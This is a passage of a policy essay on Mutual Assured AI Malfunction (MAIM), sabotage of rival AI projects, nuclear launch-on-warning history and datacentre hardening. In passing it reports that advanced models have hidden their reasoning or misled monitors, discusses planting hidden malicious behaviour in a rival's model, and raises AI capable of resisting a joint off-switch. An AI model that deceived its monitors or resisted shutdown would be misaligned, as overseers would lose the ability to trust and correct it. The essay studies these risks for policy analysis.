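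A rival can learn from such glimpses that a model exists and is very good at mathematics or hacking, but not whether it is designing its successors without human direction. A model already on sale could be doing that too, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internal deployment by what a laboratory uses a model for, such as AI research, even if the public can also use it. A government looking for a recursion would learn more from a laboratory's work logs than from its list of products.

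Spies might obtain those logs. Delaney argues in his IAPS review that American security is probably too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside American projects. He adds that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on it. China could know exactly which experiments a laboratory was running and still misjudge whether they would lead to a decisive advantage.

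Developers have trouble understanding their own systems too. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it. A spy who copied all the laboratory's records would have the same trouble understanding the systems.

The American government may not see much more than other outsiders. In June 2026 it created a voluntary process for testing powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that officials asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early versions. The America First Policy Institute warns that models meant only for internal use could escape this process. It adds that the government cannot see into some developers at all, including Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

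A denial is one of the simplest ways to calm a crisis, but it is less effective when a government can't see what its own companies are doing. If Chinese officials asked whether an American company had begun a recursion, American officials might not know. Even an honest denial would carry little weight if Beijing knew how little Washington could see. Knowing that hidden models exist could also make China more suspicious in general, perhaps enough to treat an ambiguous sign as a reason to attack.

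### When uncertainty discourages a strike

Ignorance can also make a state more cautious, a possibility Rehman discusses for nuclear forces. If AI helps states hide and disguise their weapons, a government that cannot tell where its rival's weapons are, or how many would survive a first strike, has less reason to launch one. But the concealment may also lead rivals to race for more arms and spy more aggressively.

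This applies only partly to AI, because a state can be uncertain about two things. It may not know how far along its rival is, which is the uncertainty that worries Arnold. It also may not know whether sabotage would work, for example because the rival could be running a copy of its model at a secret site.

Doubts about whether sabotage would work raise the threshold for an attack. Suppose a strike would disable the known datacentres half the time, but there is a 40% chance that the project could continue elsewhere, so the chance of success falls from 50% to 30%. The calmer state's threshold then rises from 40% to 67%, and the frightened state's from 10% to 17%. The frightened state would no longer attack on the weaker sign, which implied a 12% chance of a recursion, but it would still attack on the stronger one.

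A rival that can hide its backup copies can probably hide its progress too, so the two kinds of uncertainty tend to grow together. Abecassis, in MIRI's critique of MAIM, says that uncertainty "cuts both ways". It could encourage restraint, or worst-case thinking and risky attempts to avoid a defeat that seems inevitable. In the model, the outcome seems to depend on what leaders think they would lose by waiting. Uncertainty is a good reason to do nothing if they expect to survive a mistake, but if they don't, they may attack even though they doubt it will work.

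### Would a faster race be safer?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the arrival of AGI is less dangerous than a long period before it in which states know that something transformative is coming but not how close their rivals are. She therefore suggests that it might be better to get through that period quickly.

Kreps's argument draws on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive will assume the worst and respond in kind. Eventually it may prefer striking early to facing a stronger enemy later. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union lived with deep uncertainty from 1945 to 1962 and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons were, because nobody can count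 algorithms the way they count missiles.

A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for such crises. Kreps also hopes AGI would help by simulating how a rival might interpret a blockade or new military doctrine and warning leaders about consequences they had overlooked.

Whether a shorter period is safer depends on how much it raises the risk in each year. If there is a 5% chance of a serious crisis in each of 20 years of uncertainty, the chance of at least one is 64%. A three-year race would be safer only if its annual risk stayed below about 29%, which is nearly six times the 5% risk.

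In his chapter of the same collection, Miles Brundage says he thinks speed is itself dangerous. He observes that AI companies once held models back for many months before release but now often give outside testers only days or weeks, a change he attributes partly to competition. He also notes that the nuclear standoff became fairly stable only after a long period of strategic thinking, diplomacy and military dialogue. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a state might then attack on incomplete information.

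Kreps's case for speed assumes enough transparency for governments to follow one another's benchmark results, training scale and other signs of capability. Much of her argument depends on this transparency, which she recognises would be hard to secure. A state that opens up while another hides may fall behind. The collection's editors ask whether competition makes transparency less likely, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that it may, since AI progress was very fast that year but the best models were often out of public view.

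Different timelines explain some of the disagreement. Kreps, writing in 2025, expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If AGI is 20 years away, a long period of uncertainty is a serious danger, and faster progress could shorten it. If AGI is only a year or two away, a faster race would shorten that period very little and give governments even less time to check a warning. Brundage's concern therefore seems more relevant in late 2026, even if his date proves too early, but Kreps's case for openness applies on either timeline.

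### Can threats produce transparency?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to get that openness by threatening maiming attacks. Abecassis calls this plan circular because a convincing threat already requires the visibility it is meant to produce.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with each state relying on its own spies and hackers, and develop into international verification. The threat of sabotage would make rivals more willing to accept measures such as tracking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect datacentres. As visibility improved, states could enforce more precise limits.

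A threat can work with imperfect information, which answers the logical objection. A laboratory that thinks spies have a 50% chance of discovering a recursion has some reason not to start one. A state could also threaten to act if a rival refuses an inspection, since it can observe a refusal without spies.

How much a state can learn from a refusal depends on why laboratories refuse. Suppose a warning sign has raised a state's estimate of the chance that a laboratory is running a recursion to 30%, so it demands an inspection. If 90% of laboratories running a recursion would refuse, but only 30% of harmless ones would, a refusal raises the estimate to 56%. If instead 80% of harmless laboratories would refuse, because they fear that the inspectors would steal their research, the estimate rises only to about 33%.

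The gradual approach therefore needs inspections that innocent companies can accept without revealing their secrets. Arnold complains that MAIM relies on AI-assisted verification tools that do not yet exist and may come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that work since *Superintelligence Strategy* has shown early promise.

Their answer also leaves the most dangerous period at the beginning. States would have to make threats, and perhaps carry them out, while they still depended on espionage and were most likely to make mistakes. If verification took five years to develop and a recursion began in two, verification would not be ready in time.

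Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence. But they also expect countries to become more accepting of sabotage against dangerous AI projects, which could make governments act on weaker evidence. If greater acceptance halved the harm the calmer state expected from attacking, its threshold would fall from 40% to 20%. The warning sign that left it 30% sure would then be enough for it to attack.

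Company reporting inside the United States could make verification between countries easier. The America First Policy Institute suggests that companies could report regularly on their best undisclosed models, including test results and how much computing power they use internally. American officials would then know the answer if China asked about a suspicious project, but they would still need a way to prove it without revealing how the models worked.

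## How does this pressure differ from nuclear launch on warning?

Critics who compare MAIM to a hair trigger are borrowing an image from nuclear strategy, where it refers to launch on warning, or firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands. A government in that position has the same basic problem as one that suspects its rival of starting an intelligence recursion. It may act on uncertain evidence because it fears it won't be able to act later.

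### Why a state might launch on warning

A missile in an underground silo cannot move, and the enemy knows where it is. If the enemy's missiles are accurate enough to destroy it in the silo, its owner may want to launch it while the incoming missiles are still in the air.

American planners overestimated this danger. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, US intelligence estimates leaned towards the worst case on Soviet missile accuracy. A senior Soviet official's archive later showed that, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its missiles still could not threaten American silos as planners had feared.

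A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to a report to the US Senate by Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles several minutes later. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so each provides a check on the other.

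The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the American launch process takes two minutes for silo-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for officers to identify the attack, report it up the chain of command and explain the options, and for the president to choose. An attack from a nearby submarine could leave even less. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* estimates that the president would have between zero and 20 minutes. After a false report of a missile launch off Oregon, the White House aide William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

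A state with a secure second strike escapes most of this pressure because it can still retaliate after an attack. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an enemy cannot find them to destroy them. The Soviet Union also relied on mobile launchers. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites a Soviet document which assumed that only about 15% of these launchers would survive an attack, but that the survivors could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure.

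A state that can retaliate after being hit needs to be much surer of an attack before it launches on warning. Suppose that launching on a false alarm starts a war that a state counts as a loss of 1,000 units. If the alarm is true, launching before impact gains 500 units for a state that keeps all its weapons in silos, but only 10 for a state whose submarines can retaliate later anyway. The first state would launch if it were more than 67% sure of the attack, while the second would need to be more than 99% sure.

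Some officials wanted the option to launch on warning mainly to deter a Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that it would make an attack on American silos risky and unattractive. Robert McNamara, an earlier defence secretary, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. Odom objected in 1979 that the warning systems weren't good enough, and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Firing them also wouldn't stop the Soviet missiles already on their way.

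### The false attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same images appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

Software that simulated a Soviet attack, used for testing NORAD's computers, somehow got into the live warning display, and NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

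In a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown explained to Carter what had stopped the alarm. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at the other command posts received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, and they noticed the mismatch within a minute. An emergency conference one level below the president judged the attack false in under six minutes.

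Brown had reason to reassure the president, and other accounts are less reassuring than his. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

Sources also disagree about when the most famous part of the story happened. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, said Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when NORAD again sent messages reporting missiles that did not exist. Investigators blamed the 1980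 alarm on a faulty chip that put 2s where there should have been zeros.

These were the worst of many alarms. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four went on to the next level, which brought in more senior officials, and none reached the level that included the president. A good warning system therefore detects attacks and also gives people a quick, routine way to dismiss false alarms.

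That record comes from a period without a direct superpower crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier if political tensions had been serious or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Soviet officers might also have seen the American precautions and taken their own. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, an American defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

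### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. These were false alarms caused by sunlight on high clouds. Soviet relations with the West were very tense, and Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the United States was openly planning to put new missiles in Europe.

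Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false and reported this to his superiors. According to Physics Today, he reasoned that a real attack would involve a barrage of missiles, since five could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual when the missiles should have come into view.

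Podvig (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022) praises Petrov's judgement but thinks the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is overstated. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's bunker, and someone there would very probably have recognised the false alarm. Even if nobody had, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command. Podvig explains that the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, and that the preliminary command made it able to. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone ordered a launch.

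Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied American and Soviet command systems, thought that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as Soviet sensors improved. The National Security Archive notes that there is too little documentary evidence to settle the matter. Podvig explains the procedure in more detail and suggests that Petrov was one of several safeguards. Still, nobody can know how Soviet leaders would have reacted if he had confirmed an attack.

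### What the three powers do now

The United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles before an attack lands. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* stresses that the president has other choices and doesn't have to use the missiles or lose them. George W. Bush criticised the high alert level while running for president, and Barack Obama called for planners to rely less on rapid launch, but neither changed the posture. According to War on the Rocks, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have estimated that hundreds of the missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike.

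Russia's doctrine now mentions launch on warning explicitly. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory or its allies'. In 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which include aircraft. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that Russia's basic procedures have probably changed little since Soviet times. Russia has also reportedly kept Perimeter, a semi-automated system for ordering retaliation if an attack cuts off its leaders.

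China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but American defence officials think it is moving towards launch on warning as it fills new silos and builds early-warning satellites. Rehman notes in his Modern War Institute article that Washington and Beijing have both promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate" human decisions. That is compatible with the promise but could still leave people less time to think.

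### The two decisions compared

| | Launch on warning | Maiming attack |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A report that an attack is under way | A forecast about where a research project will lead |
| Kind of evidence | Heat and radar signals from separate sensors | Spies' reports, chip purchases, published models |
| Time available | Minutes | Usually days to months |
| What waiting may lose | Missiles in silos | The chance to stop the project |
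| What the act does | Hits the enemy's territory, but doesn't stop the incoming missiles | Delays or disables the project |
| Can the attacker undo it? | No | It can stop covert sabotage partway, but cannot take back a missile strike |
| Can the victim still retaliate? | Yes, with its whole arsenal if the alarm was false | Yes, since its nuclear forces are intact |

The extra time is the greatest advantage of the AI case. In 1979 officers needed almost six minutes to dismiss the alarm, about a fifth of a land-based missile's flight time. A fifth of a ten-week recursion is two weeks, in which analysts could question a source again, ask an ally what it had seen, or contact the rival government.

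A state can also start with a small act of sabotage. During the early missile age, officials on the National Security Council's planning board pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, could not turn back, and doubted that the United States should fire them based on a warning system alone. Covert sabotage is more like sending the bombers, because a government can spoil one training run, look for new evidence and stop if it was wrong.

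Mistaken sabotage is also far less destructive than a mistaken nuclear launch. But a government that risks only a diplomatic quarrel will act on weaker evidence than one that risks nuclear war, so mistakes are more likely. In the earlier examples, the state with submarines would launch nuclear missiles only if it were more than 99% sure of an attack, whereas the calmer government in the strike-or-wait model would sabotage an AI project at just over 40%.

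### An alarm that nobody can switch off

Officers can tell within about half an hour whether a nuclear alarm was false, because any missiles would have arrived by then, but a suspicion about an AI project can last for years. If analysts fear recursive self-improvement and see no results when they expected them, they may have been wrong, or the laboratory may be slower than they thought or better at hiding its results.

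Even a weak pressure to attack can become dangerous if it lasts. Suppose a government with an unresolved suspicion has a 3% chance each month of deciding to attack. Over two years, the chance that it attacks is about 52%. More time helps only if the government can use it to learn something. Otherwise, it gives the government more chances to decide to attack.

The checks that worked in 1979 and 1983 would also be hard to reproduce. Officers could compare the computer's report with a separate sensor, and they knew roughly what a real attack would look like, so Petrov could reason that five missiles were too few. Nobody has seen a full intelligence recursion, so an analyst who finds an odd pattern in a laboratory's chip use has no known case to compare it with.

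Sabotage also offers more than a nuclear launch does. A president who launches on a true warning still loses the cities that the incoming missiles are about to hit, but a government that disables a rival's AI project in time may prevent the rival from gaining a decisive advantage at all. That advantage can seem permanent, because the rival might never let others catch up.

A surviving nuclear deterrent should ease that last fear. If James Fearon is right that AI won't let one great power safely disarm another, a government that misses its chance to sabotage can still threaten nuclear retaliation. It would keep this last means of defence even if it lost the AI race. Nuclear weapons cannot give the same reassurance against an AI that has escaped everyone's control.

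Because of these differences, the pressure to sabotage is much weaker at any given moment than the pressure to launch. But it may last far longer, and it would be easier for leaders to give in to.

### When the two pressures converge

A recursion that lasted only days would remove much of the extra time, though leaders would still have longer than a president facing incoming missiles. But intelligence agencies and cyber units need time to gather evidence and prepare an operation, whereas nuclear forces are already waiting for an order. For a government that needs eight weeks to detect and stop a recursion, three days is effectively no warning. It would have to prepare the sabotage in advance and carry it out at the first plausible sign of a recursion.

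Preparing in advance leads naturally to automation. A government might place malware in a rival's datacentre and program it to act when computing power shifts to a certain kind of research. The malware could then attack before anyone had asked whether the company was merely testing a product. Rehman warns in the Modern War Institute article that, without safeguards such as human overrides, AI could escalate a crisis faster than people can judge what is happening.

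Soviet planners considered something similar for nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Under one proposal, a command system would have ordered retaliation automatically during a period of danger, after the Soviet Union had told its enemy that the system was on. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and Podvig writes that the system never operated this way. States may find the same restraint harder to maintain for cyber sabotage, because an automated mistake would look survivable.

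Hidden access can create a separate deadline. If hackers have found one way into a laboratory and learn that its engineers will close it tonight, their government may have only hours to decide whether to act, even though the recursion could still be months away.

Both pressures could also arise in the same crisis if a state attacked datacentres with missiles. According to War on the Rocks, American sensors cannot detect whether the warheads on incoming missiles are armed. A conventional ballistic missile aimed at a datacentre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack. A large air or cruise-missile attack on Russian datacentres might also meet the condition that Russia added to its doctrine in 2024. The victim of a maiming attack could have only minutes to decide whether it was nuclear, even if the attacker had taken months to decide on it.

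### Does MAIM work like mutual assured destruction?

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a parallel to nuclear deterrence. They write that nuclear powers came to accept that any bold attempt to dominate risked "drawing a preemptive strike", and they expect AI powers to accept something similar.

Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction. In his view, peace held during the Cold War because both sides could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead relies on the first strike to keep order.

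The history is less clear-cut than this contrast implies, as Mazarr partly admits. The first integrated American nuclear war plan, in 1960, included an option to strike before an expected Soviet attack, and the National Security Archive reports that the option has remained in American plans. But when President Kennedy heard that a Soviet response to such a strike could kill 30 million Americans, he concluded that preemption was "not possible for us". The fear of retaliation made the option unattractive, which supports Mazarr's account of what kept the peace.

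The two arrangements also leave different things exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, in which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other. Each side left its cities open to attack but protected the weapons it would use to retaliate. An AI datacentre may be both a valuable economic asset and a source of military power. If states leave it exposed to discourage a bid for dominance, they also give an enemy a reason to hit it first.

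Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them. Two are that a nuclear power can be almost certain its ability to strike back will survive an attack, and that its counterattack will cause terrible damage. Nobody knows whether a state could respond after an advanced AI attack, or whether sabotage would stop a project that could move to other datacentres. A third feature is that a country under nuclear attack knows whom to punish, but the victim of an AI attack might not, because AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods.

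Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these objections judge MAIM as if it were deterrence by retaliation. MAIM is a threat to disrupt a project before it succeeds. The threatening state doesn't need to survive an attack and hit back, and the developer doesn't need to know who might sabotage it. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even though real-world conditions have strained its assumptions, including rational leaders and secure second strikes.

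This is a convincing account of how a threat could discourage a developer, so the objection about retaliation doesn't refute MAIM. Doubts about whether sabotage would work still weaken the case for it somewhat.

But Hendrycks and Khoja concede a good deal about crisis stability in their reply. They say that states would disrupt a project when they perceived it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. A state with a secure second strike can wait for proof, as the Soviet General Staff planned to do, because its response will still work after the first explosions. Under MAIM, a response that comes too late may be worthless. Because MAIM does not rely on retaliation, it lacks the main reason that a nuclear power can risk ignoring a doubtful alarm.

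The threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a developer who races faces the threat of sabotage, but a saboteur who acts too soon faces no equivalent threat. The saboteur has to be deterred by the victim's ability to hit back by other means, and the victim cannot hit back with any confidence unless it knows who attacked.

Poor attribution could therefore make sabotage more tempting. Suppose a state expects to suffer 20 units of harm if it launches a maiming attack, 15 of them from retaliation. If the victim has only a 40% chance of identifying the attacker, the expected harm falls from 20 to 11, and the threshold for attacking falls from 40% to 22%. The victim might also blame the wrong country, which would bring a third government into the crisis.

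Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that MAIM adds to nuclear deterrence rather than replacing it. A country considering a missile strike on American datacentres would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Even a severe cyberattack might carry that risk, since the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which Wildeford and Delaney cite, allowed for a nuclear response to one. This threat restrains the most violent maiming attacks, but it is a much weaker deterrent against corrupting a training run, which nobody would answer with a nuclear weapon. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepts that mutual assured destruction is "much more stable" but thinks they overstate the obstacles to making MAIM work.

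The closest substitute for a secure second strike would be a reliable way to stop a rival's project late in its development. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches", which would let several states disable AI projects together. A government that trusted such a switch could wait through an ambiguous warning, knowing it could still act once the facts were clear. The government would have to trust that the rival had no second project outside the switch's reach, and that the switch would still work on an AI capable of resisting it.

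## Would protecting AI facilities calm a crisis or hasten a strike?

A government that fears a rival's AI project has to judge what sabotage would achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be very effective because large AI projects are so hard to protect, and they want states to leave them vulnerable. Several critics think sabotage would only delay a project, and some of them want AI projects to be much better protected.

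### How much could sabotage achieve?

AI projects are exposed mainly because they are so big. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that a datacentre that takes two years to build on the surface would take six to ten years to build underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that fixing every weakness would make a developer much less competitive.

Commercial datacentres have already been attacked. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then issued a target list naming dozens of facilities run by American companies.

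Hitting a few buildings close to home is much easier than disabling a great power's AI programme, which Mazarr thinks has too many targets for a conventional attack. Abecassis thinks disabling one would also be difficult with subtler methods. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice a corrupted run and go back to a saved copy. Malware that damages chips would probably miss many of its targets, as Stuxnet did, because organisations use different kinds of hardware and operators could cut the power before it spread.

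The number of targets an attacker must hit depends on its aim. Interrupting one training run may require disabling only one building. To stop the target country from restarting training elsewhere, the attacker would have to disable most of that country's other large datacentres and prevent it from replacing them.

A country could replace lost computing power quickly. Suppose its AI computing power triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the country is back to its original level in about seven months. Its government could also take chips from other users. Suppose the leading laboratory has a fifth of the country's chips and an attack destroys 60% of the total. If the government gave the laboratory all the remaining chips, the laboratory would have twice as many as before.

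An attacker could slow the recovery by also hitting chip factories. But that works best early, before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs, when the attacker has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

Bombing datacentres also leaves developers' knowledge intact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that better algorithms, better chips and ways of training across scattered sites will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced AI without big datacentres. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress but probably not halt it permanently.

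Sabotage might do more lasting harm by destroying trust in a model. In his IAPS review, Oscar Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model, or merely claim that it had. American commanders might then refuse to rely on the model for military work, and a decisive advantage would have to come from that work. Saved copies would help less here, because developers may not know which ones are clean.

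### What if sabotage only buys time?

A delay can still matter, because a decisive advantage depends on the gap between rivals. If the United States is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by four, China takes a one-month lead. That may be enough to remove China's fear, but the United States then has the same reason to sabotage China.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, so delay may be enough for them, but the saboteur may have to keep attacking. If a state attacks every six months for five years, and each attack has a 10% chance of starting a serious crisis, the chance of at least one crisis is 65%. The victim also repairs the weakness that allowed each attack, so the saboteur then needs a new way in or a heavier weapon.

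A government determined to race is even harder to deter. Suppose it values dominance at 1,000 and thinks sabotage would cut its chance of getting there from 50% to 40%. Racing still has an expected value of 400. To deter it, the threatening state has to add at least 400 of expected harm. Attacks on AI facilities alone may not inflict that much, in which case the state would have to threaten power grids, ports or armed forces too.

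Abecassis warns about this drift from denial to punishment. Successful denial removes the danger that prompted it, but punishment may leave the threatened state in a wider war with a rival whose AI project is still running.

Abecassis does think a weaker threat might be enough, because leaders are often averse to risk. They might decline to race if they were nearly sure to lose a massive investment, even when the expected gain was larger. This argument supports MAIM only if sabotage is reliable, which is the point in dispute.

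### The case for leaving projects exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that great powers reach understandings not to fortify their AI projects, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. A country able to block retaliation could attack without fear, so its rival might treat a missile shield as preparation for war. Similarly, a developer safe from sabotage could begin an intelligence recursion that nobody could stop. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone can spark fears.

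Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiation would give other states "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions", and that those states could then justifiably consider further steps. They think an opaque and heavily hardened race would lead to panic.

According to Delaney, a supporter of MAIM should want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and can disable a project by hacking instead of with missiles. Supporters should also want datacentres built far from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate.

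The treaty analogy is imperfect because a missile interceptor has one main purpose, while a laboratory's security must also guard against thieves, terrorists and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. An agreement not to fortify would therefore have to distinguish ordinary security from preparation for a bid for dominance, even though the same measures may serve both.

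The treaty also let the superpowers protect some targets. In its original form, it allowed each side to defend its capital and one field of missile silos, and it left submarines free to hide. The exposed cities were fairly safe because attacking them would have brought nuclear retaliation without removing any threat. An exposed AI project is in more danger because a frightened rival has a good reason to attack it.

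Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares AI security to the security of nuclear command systems. The United States and China might occasionally like to break into each other's command systems, but on the whole each would rather the other's were secure. He thinks they might also benefit if both had strong AI security, even against each other, and suggests that they agree on a minimum standard for the five to ten most capable projects. Secure chips may need designs that researchers everywhere have tested and published. If so, the two countries may have to choose between working together to protect both and leaving both insecure.

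### The case for resilience

The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed for the United States in April 2026, combines a more resilient American AI ecosystem with ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route AI development takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

In the strike-or-wait model, resilience lowers s, the chance that sabotage stops the project. If s falls from 50% to 10%, the calmer state, which expects to lose 100 from a rival's dominance, no longer attacks, however suspicious it is. The frightened state, which expects to lose 400, needs to be 50% sure that the project is dangerous before it attacks, up from 10%.

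Countering a rival's weapons instead lowers the loss that a state expects if the rival pulls ahead. If better defences cut that loss from 400 to 100, the state's threshold for attacking rises from 10% to 40%. The rival can still sabotage the state's AI projects as easily as before, so this kind of protection doesn't give the rival a deadline for attacking.

Protection calms only the country that has it. If the United States became confident that it could survive a Chinese superintelligence, American leaders would have less reason to attack China. Chinese leaders would be just as afraid of an American superintelligence as before, and better-protected American datacentres would leave them less able to prevent one.

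*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned online review of the Rideout strategy, objects that Beijing could interpret hardening as preparation for a breakout. It offers no evidence about how Chinese officials think, but the worry is plausible given how Hendrycks and Khoja themselves interpret hardened projects. The review also expects redundancy and dispersal to take money and engineers away from research. Hendrycks and Khoja consider that diversion a benefit when it happens to a determined racer.

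Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments need to decide which AI facilities and tasks can go in which countries, and on what conditions. Spreading datacentres abroad gives an attacker more targets to hit. It may also put some of them where an enemy can attack them without striking American soil, as Iran did, and it may draw the host country into the conflict.

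### The danger while the defences go up

Defences around AI facilities discourage an attack once they are finished, but building them gives the rival a reason to attack before they are ready. The strength of that reason depends on whether the rival loses its ability to attack faster than it learns about the project.

In the earlier case, a project has an even chance of being dangerous, and the chance of successful sabotage falls from 50% to 20%. Suppose that hardening causes the fall, and that the threatened government will learn in six months whether the project is dangerous. If hardening takes six months, the government finds out just as the defences are finished, when sabotage has a 20% chance of working. If hardening takes five years at a steady pace, sabotage still has a 47% chance of working when the government finds out.

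| Expected loss | Calmer state (L = 100) | Frightened state (L = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 45 | 120 |
| Wait six months, with hardening that takes six months | 50 | 170 |
| Wait six months, with hardening that takes five years | 36.5 | 116 |

Both states prefer to strike at once if hardening is fast and to wait if it is slow. The frightened state only slightly prefers waiting, and that preference disappears if its government doesn't expect to have better intelligence in six months, because it would then lose by waiting and gain nothing.

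Slow hardening may also come too late. If superintelligence is two years away, a five-year programme will have cut the chance of successful sabotage only to 38% by then. The pace least likely to provoke an attack is therefore of little use if AI is advancing quickly.

Two rivals could agree to harden their AI facilities together, which would help with the preemptive spiral. In the earlier example, striking first made sense only if it cut the rival's chance of hitting back to below 80%, and a first strike would be less likely to do that if both sides had hardened.

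Mutual hardening does less to ease the fear of a rival's lead, because protecting both countries' laboratories also removes the follower's means of stopping the leader. The two countries are also unlikely to finish hardening at the same time. If American defences were ready a year before China's, Chinese projects would be exposed for that year to a country with less to fear from Chinese cyberattacks.

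Announcing the hardening in advance would let a government explain that it was protecting its models from thieves and criminals, but it would also tell the rival how long it had left to attack before the datacentre was secure. Hardening in secret reveals no such deadline, but a rival whose hackers suddenly lose access may assume the worst.

A more promising approach might be to let the rival see more as it becomes less able to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn about a race that is both opaque and heavily hardened, so their warning doesn't rule out projects that are protected but open to inspection. If inspectors could lower a frightened government's estimate of the danger from 50% to 5%, it would have no reason to attack, even as its chance to do so shrank. It would still lose some protection, because if the developer later expelled the inspectors, the government would face a project it could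 neither see nor easily stop. It might reasonably ask for inspections to begin well before the hardening did.

### Would better cyber defences leave only missiles?

Even a completed defence could be dangerous if it stopped hackers but not missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect major AI projects to have much better security than today's, partly because developers could use many AIs to find and fix bugs. Better physical security and surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. A state that still wanted to deter its rival would then have to rely on threatening a missile attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced model at a particular datacentre, fires missiles at the site, and risks a nuclear war.

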